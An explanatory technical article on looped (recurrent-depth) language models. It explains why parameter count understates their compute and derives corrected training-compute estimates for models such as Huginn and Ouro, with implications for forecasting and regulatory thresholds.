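# Recurrent depth and the gap between parameter count and compute in AI forecasting and regulation

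## Parameters, operations and repeated layers

A looped model, or recurrent-depth model, is a language model that runs some of its layers several times for each piece of text it processes, using the same stored weights each time. This adds computation without making the model larger. The difference matters because people who estimate the cost of a closed model, forecast AI progress or write legal thresholds often start from a model's size, or from an amount of training computation calculated from its size.

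Suppose two models each store 8 billion weights, spread evenly over 32 layers. The first runs every layer once, while the second runs its middle 16 layers four times and the rest once. Both take up the same disk space, and a developer could accurately describe either as having 8 billion parameters, but the second does two and a half times as much arithmetic for every word it reads or writes.

### Why size stood for so much

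A parameter, or weight, is a number that training adjusts. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words), represents each token as a long list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer first mixes information from other tokens into each token's list, a step called attention, and then processes each list separately. The model uses the last layer's output to assign a probability to every possible next token.

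A forward pass is one trip through the stack. Its compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A weight normally takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N parameters uses about 2N FLOP per token. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives this estimate, which leaves out the embedding table that turns tokens into numbers and the part of attention's compute that grows with the length of the text. That part is minor unless the text has many more tokens than there are numbers in the list representing each token.

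Training adds a backward pass, which works back through the same layers from the prediction error to find how each weight should change. This takes roughly twice as much compute as the forward pass, bringing the total to about 6 FLOP per parameter per training token. Multiplying by the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D, gives the 6ND rule for training compute. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) still gives 2N FLOP per token for the forward pass and twice that for the backward pass as the limiting case for large models, so the rule still works well for ordinary transformers.

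This arithmetic assumes that each weight is used once per token. If so, N determines the memory a model needs and the computation per token, and N and the number of training tokens together determine most of the training compute. N also tracked ability. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the scaling-law literature as finding that performance depends very strongly on the number of parameters and much less on other design choices. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes model size as the historical driver of progress, with data and compute growing alongside it. People therefore got used to quoting N as a measure of both the resources a model needs and its quality, and this mostly worked.

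### Prelude, repeated block, coda

*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) presents the clearest layout of a looped model. Huginn, the 3.5-billion-parameter model trained for the paper, has three groups of layers.

The opening layers, or prelude, run once and turn the tokens x into an internal representation e. Next comes the repeated block. It starts from a state of random numbers, s₀, and on every loop it takes in two things, the state from the previous loop and the prelude's output e. A small extra layer joins the two and squeezes them back to the normal width, and the block's own layers then produce the next state. After r loops the closing layers, or coda, run once and turn the final state into probabilities p for the next token. In symbols, with P, R and C for the three groups:

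$$e = P(x), \qquad s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}) \ \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, r, \qquad p = C(s_r)$$

The model feeds e back in on every loop, which Geiping and colleagues explain by analogy with gradient descent, a procedure that improves a guess by small repeated steps. Each step needs the data again to determine which way to move. If e came in only at the start, its influence would have to survive every later loop inside the state. To explain why the first and last layers stay outside the loop, they cite studies of ordinary transformers in which the layers at the two ends differ noticeably from the rest, while the middle layers are nearly interchangeable, so the middle is the natural place to reuse weights.

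Huginn was trained with a loop count that varied randomly around an average of 32. The finished model works at many loop counts, so whoever runs it can choose one.

Not every looped model has this sandwich shape. Saunshi and colleagues mostly repeat the entire stack, as do Zhu and colleagues in their Ouro models. A model that repeats the entire stack has no prelude or coda apart from the conversion of tokens into numbers and back.

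### Counting weights and counting uses

*How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) splits the parameter count N into N_once, the parameters used once per token, and N_rec, the parameters in the repeated block. The block runs r times, so a model with r = 1 is an ordinary transformer. The forward pass takes about 2(N_once + r × N_rec) FLOP per token.

The quantity in the brackets is the unrolled parameter count: the size of an ordinary model that does the same computation per token. With f for the looped share, N_rec divided by N, it comes out as

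$$N_{\text{once}} + r\,N_{\text{rec}} = N\,[\,1 + f\,(r-1)\,]$$

In the example from the beginning, the middle 16 of 32 layers hold half the weights. So N_once and N_rec are 4 billion each, f is 0.5 and r is 4. The unrolled parameter count is 4 + 4 × 4 = 20 billion, which is 2.5 times N, and a forward pass costs about 40 billion FLOP per token where the ordinary model needs 16 billion. Effective depth, the number of layer applications that a token passes through with repeats included, goes from 32 to 8 + 4 × 16 + 8 = 80. (The small layer that feeds e back in costs something too. In Schwethelm and colleagues' models it adds 3.3 per cent to the forward pass at r = 4.)

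An outsider can learn little from the loop count without knowing what share of the weights is looped. Running a tenth of the weights four times raises the computation per token by 30 per cent, while running all of them four times quadruples it.

Huginn is a more extreme case. It has about 1.5 billion parameters in the prelude and coda, 1.5 billion in the repeated block and 0.5 billion in the embedding table, which it also uses at the end to score the next token. At 32 loops, the model unrolls to 2 + 32 × 1.5 = 50 billion parameters, about 14 times the stored size. At 8 loops, the same weights unroll to 14 billion. So the compute per token for a model like this depends on the number of loops, which is a setting and can't be determined from the weights.

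Looping does save memory for weights. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the architecture of language models, analyzes Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model from July 2026 that runs its 22 layers twice. It needs about as much computation as a model with 44 distinct layers, in both training and use. Looping also doesn't shrink the cache in which a model keeps its intermediate results for earlier tokens, because the second pass through a layer produces different results from the first and needs its own entries. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing the cache between the two passes, which halved its size but made the model worse, and they released the version with separate caches. According to Geiping and colleagues, looping also helps when training on many chips at once, because the chips do more arithmetic per weight and so spend less of their time exchanging data.

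The unrolled count measures compute but is easily mistaken for a measure of quality. Geiping and colleagues write that their model improves up to a "computation load" equivalent to 50 billion parameters. During the excitement about looped models in September 2026, *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, reported that the small model achieves the results of a 50-billion-parameter one, which Geiping and colleagues do not claim.

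The equivalent parameter count measures a model's quality by the size of an ordinary model that reaches the same loss (the average error in predicting the next token) on the same data. It can differ from both the number of parameters stored and the size implied by training compute, so which number to use as the model's size depends on the question. For example, one of Schwethelm and colleagues' looped models, with r = 4, stores 410 million parameters, predicts text about as well as an ordinary model of 580 million, and takes as much compute to train as an ordinary model of 1 billion.

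### From the Universal Transformer to commercial models

The idea is almost as old as the transformer. *Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) adapted the older recurrent neural network, which reuses its weights as it moves from one word to the next. The new model instead reused its weights to revise the representations of all words in parallel, over repeated steps. The paper also tested a halting mechanism that lets each position stop at a different step. On a set of question-answering puzzles, the average number of steps rose with the number of facts a question required, from 2.3 for one fact to 3.1 for two and 3.8 for three.

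For some years after that, looping remained a niche. Saunshi and colleagues give the main reason, which is that a looped model predicts text less well than an ordinary model with the same computation because it has fewer weights to store information in. They found that looped models compare better on reasoning tasks. When the task was to add 32 three-digit numbers, a transformer with a single layer got no sums right, and one with twelve layers got them all right. A single layer run twelve times got 99.6 per cent right, with a twelfth of the weights of the twelve-layer model. Addition of this kind is a toy problem, but it cleanly separates the effect of depth from that of size.

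Larger training runs followed in 2025. Huginn came out in February, after training on 800 billion tokens. Zhu and colleagues released the Ouro models in October, after training them on 7.7 trillion. They started with eight loops but reduced the number to four after the loss spiked.

| Model | Distinct layers | Layers in the repeated block | Loop count | Effective depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 8 | 4 | 32 (average in training) | 132 |
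| Ouro 1.4B | 24 | 24 | 4 | 96 |
| Ouro 2.6B | 48 | 48 | 4 | 192 |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 22 | 22 | 2 | 44 |

These are all small models by the standards of 2026, but large commercial ones followed that autumn. The news magazine The Information reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth, which Raschka thinks is likely but treats as unconfirmed. In November the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.4, which has about 750 billion parameters and runs 28 of its layers twice, according to Mynavi News' *「GLM-5.4」発表。新アーキテクチャ「Loop Transformer」で推論能力を強化、ウェイトも安全性対策後公開か* (2026).

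### Mixture of experts and chains of thought

Mixture-of-experts models created a gap between parameter count and compute before looped models did, but in the opposite direction. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them, so most of the weights are unused for any given token. GLM-5, the model from which Z.ai developed GLM-5.4, stores 744 billion parameters and uses 40 billion per token, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5 Scales Up*. Using the stored parameter count in the 2N estimate would overstate GLM-5's computation nearly nineteenfold, while doing the same for a looped model would understate its computation.

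Developers usually publish both the total and active parameter counts for a mixture-of-experts model, and analysts have learned to use the active count. No similar practice exists yet for looped models. A model can also combine the two designs, as GLM-5.4 does, and analysts then have to start with the active parameters and multiply those in the repeated layers by the number of loops. In Mixture-of-Recursions, a hybrid that Raschka describes, a router chooses how many loops each token gets, so r is an average over tokens and can change with the text.

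A chain of thought is the other familiar way to use more computation on a question. The model writes out intermediate steps as text before it answers. Each of these tokens takes an ordinary forward pass, so the model generates more tokens but does the same amount of computation for each. In the running example, the looped model uses 4,000 billion FLOP for an answer of 100 tokens. The ordinary model of the same size uses 1,600 billion, and with the difference it could write 150 tokens of reasoning first. Those 150 tokens appear in the provider's logs, where somebody can count and read them, whereas the extra loops produce no text.

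Looping and chain of thought are closely related in theory. Saunshi and colleagues prove that a looped model can simulate T steps of a chain of thought with T loops, and they describe a chain of thought as a kind of loop that produces one token per round. A loop inside the model passes on much more than one token, because it carries forward the full internal state at every position. Looping has further advantages, according to Geiping and colleagues, because it needs no worked examples of reasoning to train on and because some kinds of reasoning may be hard to put into words. A looped model can still write out its reasoning, as Raschka points out, but it then produces more tokens and uses more computation for each of them.

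## Counting the training compute of a looped model

The 6ND rule counts each stored weight once per token, so it underestimates the training compute of a looped model. Correcting the estimate requires the number of loops and the share of the weights that are looped. It also requires the number of loops that the backward pass goes through, which outsiders often don't know.

### Where the six comes from

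The forward pass takes 2 FLOP per weight, and the backward pass takes twice that because it has two things to find. Training needs to know how the prediction error would change if the weight changed, so that it can adjust the weight. It also needs to know how the error would change if the weight's input changed, because the calculation for the layer below starts from that. Each takes one multiplication and one addition, so the backward pass costs 4 FLOP. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) makes the same argument for whole layers: each of the two calculations costs about as much as the layer's forward pass. Over N weights and D tokens this gives

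$$C = (2 + 4)\,N D = 6ND$$

Here D is the number of tokens processed, so a text that the model sees twice counts twice.

The backward pass can take more or less than twice the compute of the forward pass. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI training runs, puts the ratio at 1 for the first layer, which has no layer below it, and at up to 3 when training adjusts the weights after every few examples, because the adjustments then take a noticeable share of the compute. Large language models process millions of tokens between adjustments (16 million for Huginn), so 2 is a good figure for them.

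The 6ND rule comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, whose N leaves out the embedding table (the trends were cleaner that way) and the output layer, the matrix that turns the model's final state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In very small models, that matrix holds most of the parameters. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), the narrower count is 93.5 per cent below the fuller one for a model of 5.2 million parameters, but only 8.4 per cent below it at 902 million. The Chinchilla study, the other standard reference on dividing compute between parameters and data, used total parameters in the same formula, according to *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024). So "6ND" can mean two slightly different things, though the choice hardly matters for a model with many billions of parameters.

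The count also omits attention over the context. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* puts the forward compute for this attention at 2 × layers × context length × width, where width is the length of the list of numbers that represents a token. A standard layer has about 12 × width² weights, so the ratio of this attention compute to the compute for the weights is about context length / (12 × width). For Huginn, with sequences of 4,096 tokens and a width of 5,280, that is about 6 per cent. The ratio is higher for a narrow model with a long context, such as Ouro in the later part of its training.

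### What the older guides counted

Looped models already existed when the rule appeared. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* includes Universal Transformers among its comparisons. Other networks had been reusing weights for much longer, and this caused little trouble.

*Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019) estimated training costs for older recurrent networks and found that FLOP per training step grow roughly in line with parameter count. That fits 6ND well enough, because a recurrent network uses each weight about once per word and D counts the words. A looped model reuses its weights within a single token, and D doesn't count those repeats.

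Convolutional networks, long the standard design for images, apply a small set of weights at every position in a picture, so their parameter count says very little about their compute. The guide that outsiders used for networks of all these kinds avoided the problem by counting something else. In 2022 Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, in *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models*, offered two methods, one based on hardware time and one on operations. For the second, Sevilla and colleagues multiply together

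$$2 \times \text{connections} \times 3 \times \text{examples} \times \text{epochs}$$

where the 3 adds the backward pass and an epoch is one trip through the data. A connection is a place where a weight acts on an input. If four loops use a weight four times, that makes four connections, so the formula handles a looped model correctly as long as whoever applies it really does count connections.

In practice people count parameters, because developers publish those. Epoch AI's full online guide notes that forward FLOP are about twice the number of parameters in many types of layer, and this estimate is enough for an ordinary transformer. Epoch AI's current documentation still refers to connections. It says to count only the active experts in a mixture of experts, and it gives the 1:2 ratio of forward to backward compute only for "non-recurrent dense models". This restriction is sensible because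 many looped models have a different ratio.

### Charging for every loop

Suppose first that the backward pass goes through all r loops. Each time the repeated block runs, each of its weights costs 2 FLOP forward and 4 backward, just as a fresh weight would. The backward pass then adds up what it has learned about the weight from the different loops and makes one adjustment, which costs next to nothing by comparison. The result is

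$$C = 6\,(N_{\text{once}} + r\,N_{\text{rec}})\,D = 6ND\,[\,1 + f\,(r-1)\,]$$

The 6ND rule therefore underestimates training compute by a factor of 1 + f(r − 1), which is also the ratio of the unrolled parameter count to N. Training the earlier 8-billion-parameter model, which runs half its weights four times, on a trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, while the 6ND rule gives 4.8 × 10²².

*LoopMTP* (2026) describes a looped model that uses 2.49 times as much compute as an ordinary model of the same size when it runs three loops, and 7.05 times as much with nine. With f set to 0.75, the formula gives nearly the same multiples, 2.5 and 7.0.

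Looping also makes one of the two omissions matter less. The output layer usually runs only once, at the end, so its fraction of the total compute shrinks as r grows. The repeated block attends to the context on every loop, so the attention term grows with r and stays about the same fraction of the total.

### Stopping the backward pass early

Many looped models are trained with truncated backpropagation, which runs all r loops forward but computes gradients only through the last k. This saves arithmetic, and it also saves memory because the intermediate results of earlier loops don't have to be stored. Huginn was trained with k = 8. Other models compute gradients through half of their loops, and some small models built for puzzles do so through only the last one.

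The forward cost is unchanged. The backward cost, 4 FLOP per use of a weight, now applies to k loops:

$$\frac{C}{D} = 2\,(N_{\text{once}} + r\,N_{\text{rec}}) + 4\,(N_{\text{once}} + k\,N_{\text{rec}})$$

The weights outside the loop still require the full compute of both the forward and backward passes. This includes the prelude, even though it comes before all the loops that the backward pass skips. In Huginn's design, the prelude's output enters the block again on every loop, so the gradient can reach the prelude through the last k loops.

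Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Truncate or Not?*, give the same expression as 6N_once + (2r + 4k)N_rec. *Parcae* (2026) writes it as 2N̂₁ + 6N̂₂, where N̂₁ counts the weights in loops that run forward only and N̂₂ counts everything else, with each weight counted as often as it runs. The three expressions agree once their symbols are matched, but the two papers use the term "effective parameters" differently. *Parcae* uses it for N̂, a measure of compute, while Xiong and colleagues use it for the equivalent parameter count, a measure of quality. Multiplying Xiong and colleagues' "effective" figure by 6D would therefore underestimate the training compute.

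Dividing by 6N gives the factor by which 6ND falls short under truncation:

$$1 + f\,\frac{r + 2k - 3}{3}$$

An outsider who knows r and f but not k can still bound the training compute. The multiplier on 6ND is 1 + f(r − 1) at k = r and 1 + f(r − 1)/3 at k = 1. The excess over 6ND is therefore uncertain by a factor of three at most, because truncation saves only backward-pass compute and the forward pass accounts for a third of each loop's compute. In the 8-billion example, backpropagating through two of the four loops reduces the compute for a trillion tokens from 1.2 × 10²³ to 8.8 × 10²² FLOP, still well above 6ND. Schwethelm and colleagues, who truncated to half the loops in some of their runs, report savings of roughly 30 per cent per token.

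Xiong and colleagues trained nearly 600 small models to find out when a developer benefits from truncating the backward pass, and fitted a scaling law to the results. If the loop count is fixed in advance at eight, the law predicts that it is best to pass gradients through only two loops. The compute saved can go toward a larger model and more data, so reaching the same loss takes 34 per cent less compute overall. If the loop count is fixed at two, the law predicts that the full backward pass is better.

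The answer changes when the developer can also choose the loop count. Training with eight loops and gradients through two takes exactly as much compute as training with four loops and gradients through all four, since a backward pass through a loop takes twice the compute of a forward pass. Xiong and colleagues compared these two settings at five model sizes, on 17 billion tokens, and four loops with full backpropagation reached a lower loss every time. The difference in loss fell from 0.028 at the smallest size to 0.009 at the largest, which had 919 million parameters, so it's hard to be sure that the result holds for models a thousand times larger. Still, it suggests that full backpropagation is the better guess for a closed model with two or three loops, and that truncation becomes more plausible as the loop count rises.

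The same comparison shows that training compute is no longer a reliable guide to inference compute when models are looped. In an ordinary model, the forward pass uses a third of the training compute per token. The eight-loop and four-loop models took the same compute to train, but the eight-loop model runs its block twice as many times for each token it generates.

### Huginn

Geiping and colleagues publish nearly everything that the formula needs. By the breakdown given earlier, N_rec is 1.5 billion and N_once is 2 billion. (The embedding table counts toward N_once because it doubles as the output layer and so does real multiplications.) The average loop count in training was 32, the backward pass covered 8 loops, and the run took in 795 billion tokens, which the abstract of the paper rounds to 800 billion. In billions of FLOP per token:

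$$2\,(2 + 32 \times 1.5) + 4\,(2 + 8 \times 1.5) = 100 + 56 = 156$$

Multiplying this compute per token by 795 billion tokens gives 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP. The 6ND rule, with 3.5 billion parameters, gives 1.7 × 10²², which is too low by a factor of 7.4. The corrected figure is above 10²³ FLOP, which matters for some legal thresholds. Computing gradients through every loop would have raised the total to about 2.4 × 10²³. The backward pass here takes little more than half as much compute as the forward pass, instead of the usual twice as much.

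The calculation can use the average loop count even though the count was random, because forward compute rises linearly with r, so average compute equals the compute at the average count. Using the median would give too low a total, because the distribution has a long tail of very high counts and its median is only about 29. The recipe also adds one loop to every draw, which makes the true average 33 and adds 2 per cent to the total. When a draw is below 8, there are fewer than 8 loops to backpropagate through, but this happens less than 1 per cent of the time. In a model where k is close to the average loop count, short draws would be common and the formula would overstate the backward compute.

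Rounding the block's size matters more, because that size is multiplied by 32. The layer dimensions in the paper imply a block of about 1.64 billion parameters rather than the rounded 1.5 billion, which raises the compute to about 169 billion FLOP per token. Attention over the context adds another 9 billion. The total is what an ordinary model with 30 billion parameters would need, close to the 32 billion parameters that Geiping and colleagues give for comparison.

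Their hardware figures offer an independent check. Each of 4,096 GPUs ran at 52 to 64 trillion FLOP per second while the whole system processed 1 to 1.2 million tokens per second. That is about 215 billion FLOP per token, or 1.7 × 10²³ for the run. Most of the remaining gap is probably recomputation. To save memory, the training code discarded intermediate results and recalculated them during the backward pass, which amounts to a second forward pass through the last 8 loops, or about 26 billion FLOP per token. So 1.2 × 10²³ is somewhat low, but the error is small compared with the one in 6ND.

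### Ouro

The Ouro models repeat their entire stack, which makes the formula simpler, but the loop count changed during training. The total is then a sum over stages, each with its own tokens and loops:

$$C = \sum_s 6\,(N_{\text{once}} + r_s\,N_{\text{rec}})\,D_s$$

Zhu and colleagues list both numbers for every stage. They attribute the instability of the first stage to gradients compounding over many loops, which suggests a full backward pass. The output layer also counts as repeated, because training computes a prediction and a loss after every loop. The input embedding table is the only part that isn't repeated. It is a lookup that uses almost no compute, so treating all of the parameters as repeated overstates the total by several per cent.

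Zhu and colleagues trained a single 24-layer model in the first stage, then copied each of its layers to make the larger, 48-layer model and trained the two separately. The first row of the table therefore covers a single run that both models share.

| Stage | Tokens | Loops | Ouro 1.4B (10²² FLOP) | Ouro 2.6B (10²² FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, first part | 3 trillion | 8 | 20.2 | 20.2 |
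| Pre-training, second part | 3 trillion | 4 | 10.1 | 18.7 |
| Annealing on better data | 1.4 trillion | 4 | 4.7 | 8.7 |
| Long texts | 20 billion | 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Mid-training | 300 billion | 4 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Total | 7.7 trillion | | 36 | 50 |

For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, 6ND gives 6.5 × 10²² FLOP, while counting operations gives 3.6 × 10²³. The second figure is 5.6 times the first, even though the released model uses four loops, because the first 3 trillion training tokens went through eight. Applying the released model's loop count to all the tokens would miss 28 per cent of the compute.

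For the 2.6-billion-parameter model, the same shortcut of four times 6ND gives 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, close to the 5.0 × 10²³ found by summing over stages. The close match is luck, because the early version had half as many layers and ran them twice as often, so the number of layer applications per token never changed. Adding this model's total to the other model's would count their shared first stage twice. Together the two models took about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

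Attention over the context accounts for a larger share of compute in Ouro than in Huginn, because Ouro's width is only 2,048 and its training sequences were long. They went from 4,000 tokens in pre-training to 16,000, then 64,000, then 32,000. By the fraction given earlier, attention adds about 17 per cent to the compute of the layers at 4,000 tokens and well over 100 per cent at 32,000 and 64,000. The stages with the two longest lengths used few tokens, so attention adds roughly 8 × 10²² FLOP in all for the smaller model, a little under a quarter. This estimate assumes that every token attends across a full-length sequence, but many of the documents were shorter. Later fine-tuning on 8.3 million worked examples adds at most about another 5 per cent.

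Ouro can also stop looping early. After each loop, a small gate estimates whether another is worthwhile, so that easy tokens get fewer loops. This doesn't lower the training compute in the table, because the model runs every loop during training and the gate's estimates only determine how much the loss after each loop counts. The one exception is a later phase in which Zhu and colleagues train the gate alone and freeze everything else. Frozen weights need no gradients, so each loop in that phase takes about 2 FLOP per weight instead of 6.

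Early exit could lower training compute in reinforcement learning, where the model writes answers and learns from their scores, because the writing is part of the training. Zhu and colleagues tried this, but the fast software they used for generating text needs a fixed number of steps, so the model wrote its answers with all four loops. (The attempt brought no significant gain in performance either.)

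### Loops and experts together

For a mixture-of-experts model, the same mistake overstates training compute instead of understating it. Putting GLM-5's total parameters into 6ND overstates its training compute nearly nineteenfold, as it does the computation per token.

When a model both loops and routes, the formula keeps its shape but takes active parameters only. With A_once and A_rec for the active parameters outside and inside the repeated block:

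$$\frac{C}{D} = 2\,(A_{\text{once}} + r\,A_{\text{rec}}) + 4\,(A_{\text{once}} + k\,A_{\text{rec}})$$

In *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026) use the version with a full backward pass, 6 × [active parameters + (r − 1) × looped parameters] × D. They point out that the router can send a token to different experts on each loop. A token may then use many more distinct weights than the active count, but the compute stays the same because the number of active experts in each pass doesn't change.

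Both mistakes are possible with a single system, such as one of Chen and colleagues' models. It has 1.3 billion parameters, of which 0.3 billion are active, and they matched its training compute to that of an ordinary mixture of experts with 0.6 billion active. If both models trained on the same number of tokens, the looped model's unrolled active count is about 0.6 billion, and training it on a trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. Using the total parameter count in 6ND gives 7.8 × 10²¹, about twice the correct figure, although with a few more loops it would have been right by coincidence. Using the active count gives 1.8 × 10²¹, half the correct figure.

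The public figures for Z.ai's GLM-5.4 allow only a range of estimates. If the model kept GLM-5's 40 billion active parameters, the second pass through 28 of its layers puts the unrolled active count between 40 and 80 billion, whatever share of the weights those layers hold. An estimate of training compute based on the total parameter count would then be 9 to 19 times too high, while one based on the active count would be too low by a factor of two at most. These figures assume that the model looped from the start of training. If Z.ai added the second pass later, only the tokens processed after that point required the extra compute.

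## How much a repeated layer is worth compared with a new one

Running a layer a second time takes as much compute as running a new layer once, but it usually improves a model less. The size of the difference depends on what the comparison holds equal, which claims about looped models often omit.

A looped model usually performs better than an ordinary model with the same number of parameters, because it does more computation with the same weights. When both are trained with the same compute, the looped model usually ends with a higher loss, because the ordinary model can use that compute to train more distinct weights. The two can also be compared at the same effective depth, meaning that a token passes through equally many layers in both. If those layers have the same width, the compute per token is also the same, and the comparison isolates the effect of sharing weights. Sharing can make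 little difference to performance on tasks that depend mostly on depth. In Saunshi and colleagues' addition experiments, for example, a single repeated layer nearly matched twelve distinct ones.

*Closing the Loop* (2026) compares a looped model with two ordinary ones, all trained on the same text. The looped model beats the ordinary model of the same size on all 12 benchmarks. The other ordinary model takes the same compute to run as the looped model but has 3.9 billion parameters, 2.7 times as many. The looped model comes within about a point of this larger model on mathematics and reading comprehension but trails it on knowledge and common sense. The larger model also took less compute to train than the looped one.

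None of this is new. In 2020, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* compared ordinary transformers with recurrent ones and found the recurrent ones slightly better at equal parameter count and slightly worse at equal compute. Mostafa Dehghani, first author of the Universal Transformer paper, and colleagues warned in *The Efficiency Misnomer* (2021) that different measures of efficiency can rank the same models differently, so anyone who reports only one can make almost any design look efficient.

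### One law for looped and ordinary models

Schwethelm and colleagues measured the value of a loop by training 116 models with one, two, four or eight loops. Every model has an effective depth of 20 layers. The models with two, four and eight loops have two layers in the prelude, two in the coda, and a repeated block of eight, four and two layers respectively. At a given width, all the models therefore use nearly the same compute per token, but the looped ones have only 61, 41 and 31 per cent as many distinct weights as the ordinary one-loop model. The researchers used six compute budgets, from 4.64 × 10¹⁷ to 2.15 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. At each budget they tried several widths, training the wider models on fewer tokens, to find the best model for each loop count.

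More loops meant a higher loss at every compute budget. The best two-loop model's loss was 0.03 to 0.06 nats higher than the best ordinary model's (a nat is the unit of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms). The gap was 0.05 to 0.08 nats with four loops and 0.09 to 0.12 with eight. A gap of 0.06 nats means that the model assigns the correct next token a probability about 6 per cent lower on average. The penalty looks larger when measured in compute. According to the curve fitted to the ordinary models alone, an ordinary model could match the loss that the four-loop model reached at the largest budget with roughly 60 per cent of the compute, and the eight-loop model's with roughly 40 per cent.

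To turn these gaps into a single number, Schwethelm and colleagues extended the formula from the Chinchilla study, which predicts loss L from parameters N and training tokens D. In that formula, one term shrinks as the model grows, another shrinks as the data grows, and a constant E is the loss that neither can remove. The new version splits N into its two parts and gives the repeated block extra credit for its loops:

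$$L = E + A\,(N_{\text{once}} + r^{\varphi} N_{\text{rec}})^{-\alpha} + B\,D^{-\beta}$$

The bracket holds the equivalent parameter count, and φ is the recurrence-equivalence exponent. If φ were 1, running a block four times would be as good as having four distinct blocks, and the bracket would equal the unrolled parameter count. If φ were 0, the repeats would add compute without improving the model. The best fit is φ = 0.46, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.41 to 0.53. At that value, four passes multiply the block's contribution by 4 to the power 0.46, or 1.89, and eight passes by 2.6.

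Take an ordinary model with a billion parameters in 20 layers, so 50 million in each. The four-loop model of the same width has four layers outside the block and four inside it, 200 million parameters each. (The small layer that feeds the prelude's output back in brings the stored total to 410 million.) Its equivalent parameter count is

$$200 + 1.89 \times 200 \approx 580 \text{ million}$$

while its unrolled parameter count is 200 + 4 × 200 = 1,000 million. The earlier figures for this model (410 million parameters stored, the quality of 580 million, the training cost of a billion) come from this calculation, which works for the other loop counts too:

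| Loop count | Distinct layers | Parameters stored | Equivalent parameter count | Loss gap at equal training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1,000 million | 1,000 million | – |
| 2 | 12 | 610 million | 750 million | 0.03 to 0.06 |
| 4 | 8 | 410 million | 580 million | 0.05 to 0.08 |
| 8 | 6 | 310 million | 460 million | 0.09 to 0.12 |

All four models in the table take about the same compute per token. The 8-billion-parameter model runs half its weights four times, so its unrolled count is 20 billion. The law gives it an equivalent parameter count of 11.6 billion, although nobody has tested the exponent at that size.

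The estimate is fairly stable within the range tested. Fitting only the three smaller compute budgets gives φ = 0.44, and fitting only the three larger ones gives 0.49, both inside the interval. Adding models with effective depths of 18 and 24 layers, which brings the total to 240 runs, gives 0.47. Schwethelm and colleagues also trained one larger pair of models on 47 billion tokens, at about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, nearly 20 times their largest regular budget. The ordinary model had 1.14 billion parameters and the four-loop model had 464 million. The looped model's loss was 0.061 nats higher, within the range of gaps in the smaller runs.

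### What moves the exponent

The φ value of 0.46 is specific to one training recipe. When Schwethelm and colleagues passed gradients through only half of the loops, φ fell to 0.38. Each loop was worth less, probably because the early loops no longer got a direct training signal. The loss still improved, because the saved compute allowed about 30 per cent more training tokens. The best model for a given budget also became wider, so it takes more compute to run. Someone looking only at the loss would wrongly conclude that truncating the gradients made looping work better.

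Hyperconnections had the opposite effect, raising the exponent to 0.65. With them, the model carries two parallel versions of its state from loop to loop and learns how to mix them, which adds only 32 parameters to a four-loop model. Some two-loop models matched or beat ordinary ones at equal compute. In the example above, hyperconnections would raise the equivalent parameter count from 580 million to about 690 million, while truncation would lower it to about 540 million. The comparison somewhat favors looping because the ordinary models didn't get hyperconnections, which might have improved them too. Schwethelm and colleagues expect that adding them would change the result only modestly.

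The type of model also matters. *Looped Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports an exception to the usual result at equal training compute, using a 170-million-parameter model trained to fill in masked words instead of predicting the next one. Looping a few layers just before the middle gave a lower loss than not looping, but looping more layers, or layers near either end, could make the model worse than the ordinary one. This is a small experiment on an uncommon kind of language model, but it shows that the penalty isn't inevitable.

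The loop count and the looped share of a closed model's weights are enough to work out its compute per token but not its quality. Two developers could loop the same share of the weights the same number of times and get noticeably different equivalent parameter counts.

### Loops against data at a fixed size

*Parcae* reaches a more favorable conclusion about looping, also at equal training compute. Its experiments also fix the parameter count, at 140 million or 370 million, so extra compute can go only to more loops or more tokens. Increasing both works best. The best average loop count grows as compute to the power 0.40 and the best number of tokens as compute to the power 0.78, so with ten times the compute, the best choice is about 2.5 times the loops and 6 times the tokens.

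With the best loop count, the looped models reach a lower loss than unlooped models of the same size with the same compute. On Core, a collection of benchmarks, they score higher only at the larger compute budgets. At 10¹⁸ FLOP, the 140-million-parameter model scored 7.6 with two loops and 7.9 without looping, while at 6.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP it scored 16.2 with ten loops and 15.0 without. With looping, the larger model scored 1.6 points lower at 3.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and 2.0 points higher at 1.28 × 10²⁰ FLOP than it did without.

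This doesn't contradict Schwethelm and colleagues, whose ordinary models could grow with the budget. At the largest budget in *Parcae*, the unlooped 140-million-parameter model trains on several hundred tokens per parameter, where the Chinchilla study recommends about 20. At that point, another pass over the small set of weights helps more than additional text, but a larger ordinary model would be the obvious way to spend the compute. The comparison in *Parcae* is relevant to developers who are limited by memory, as on a phone.

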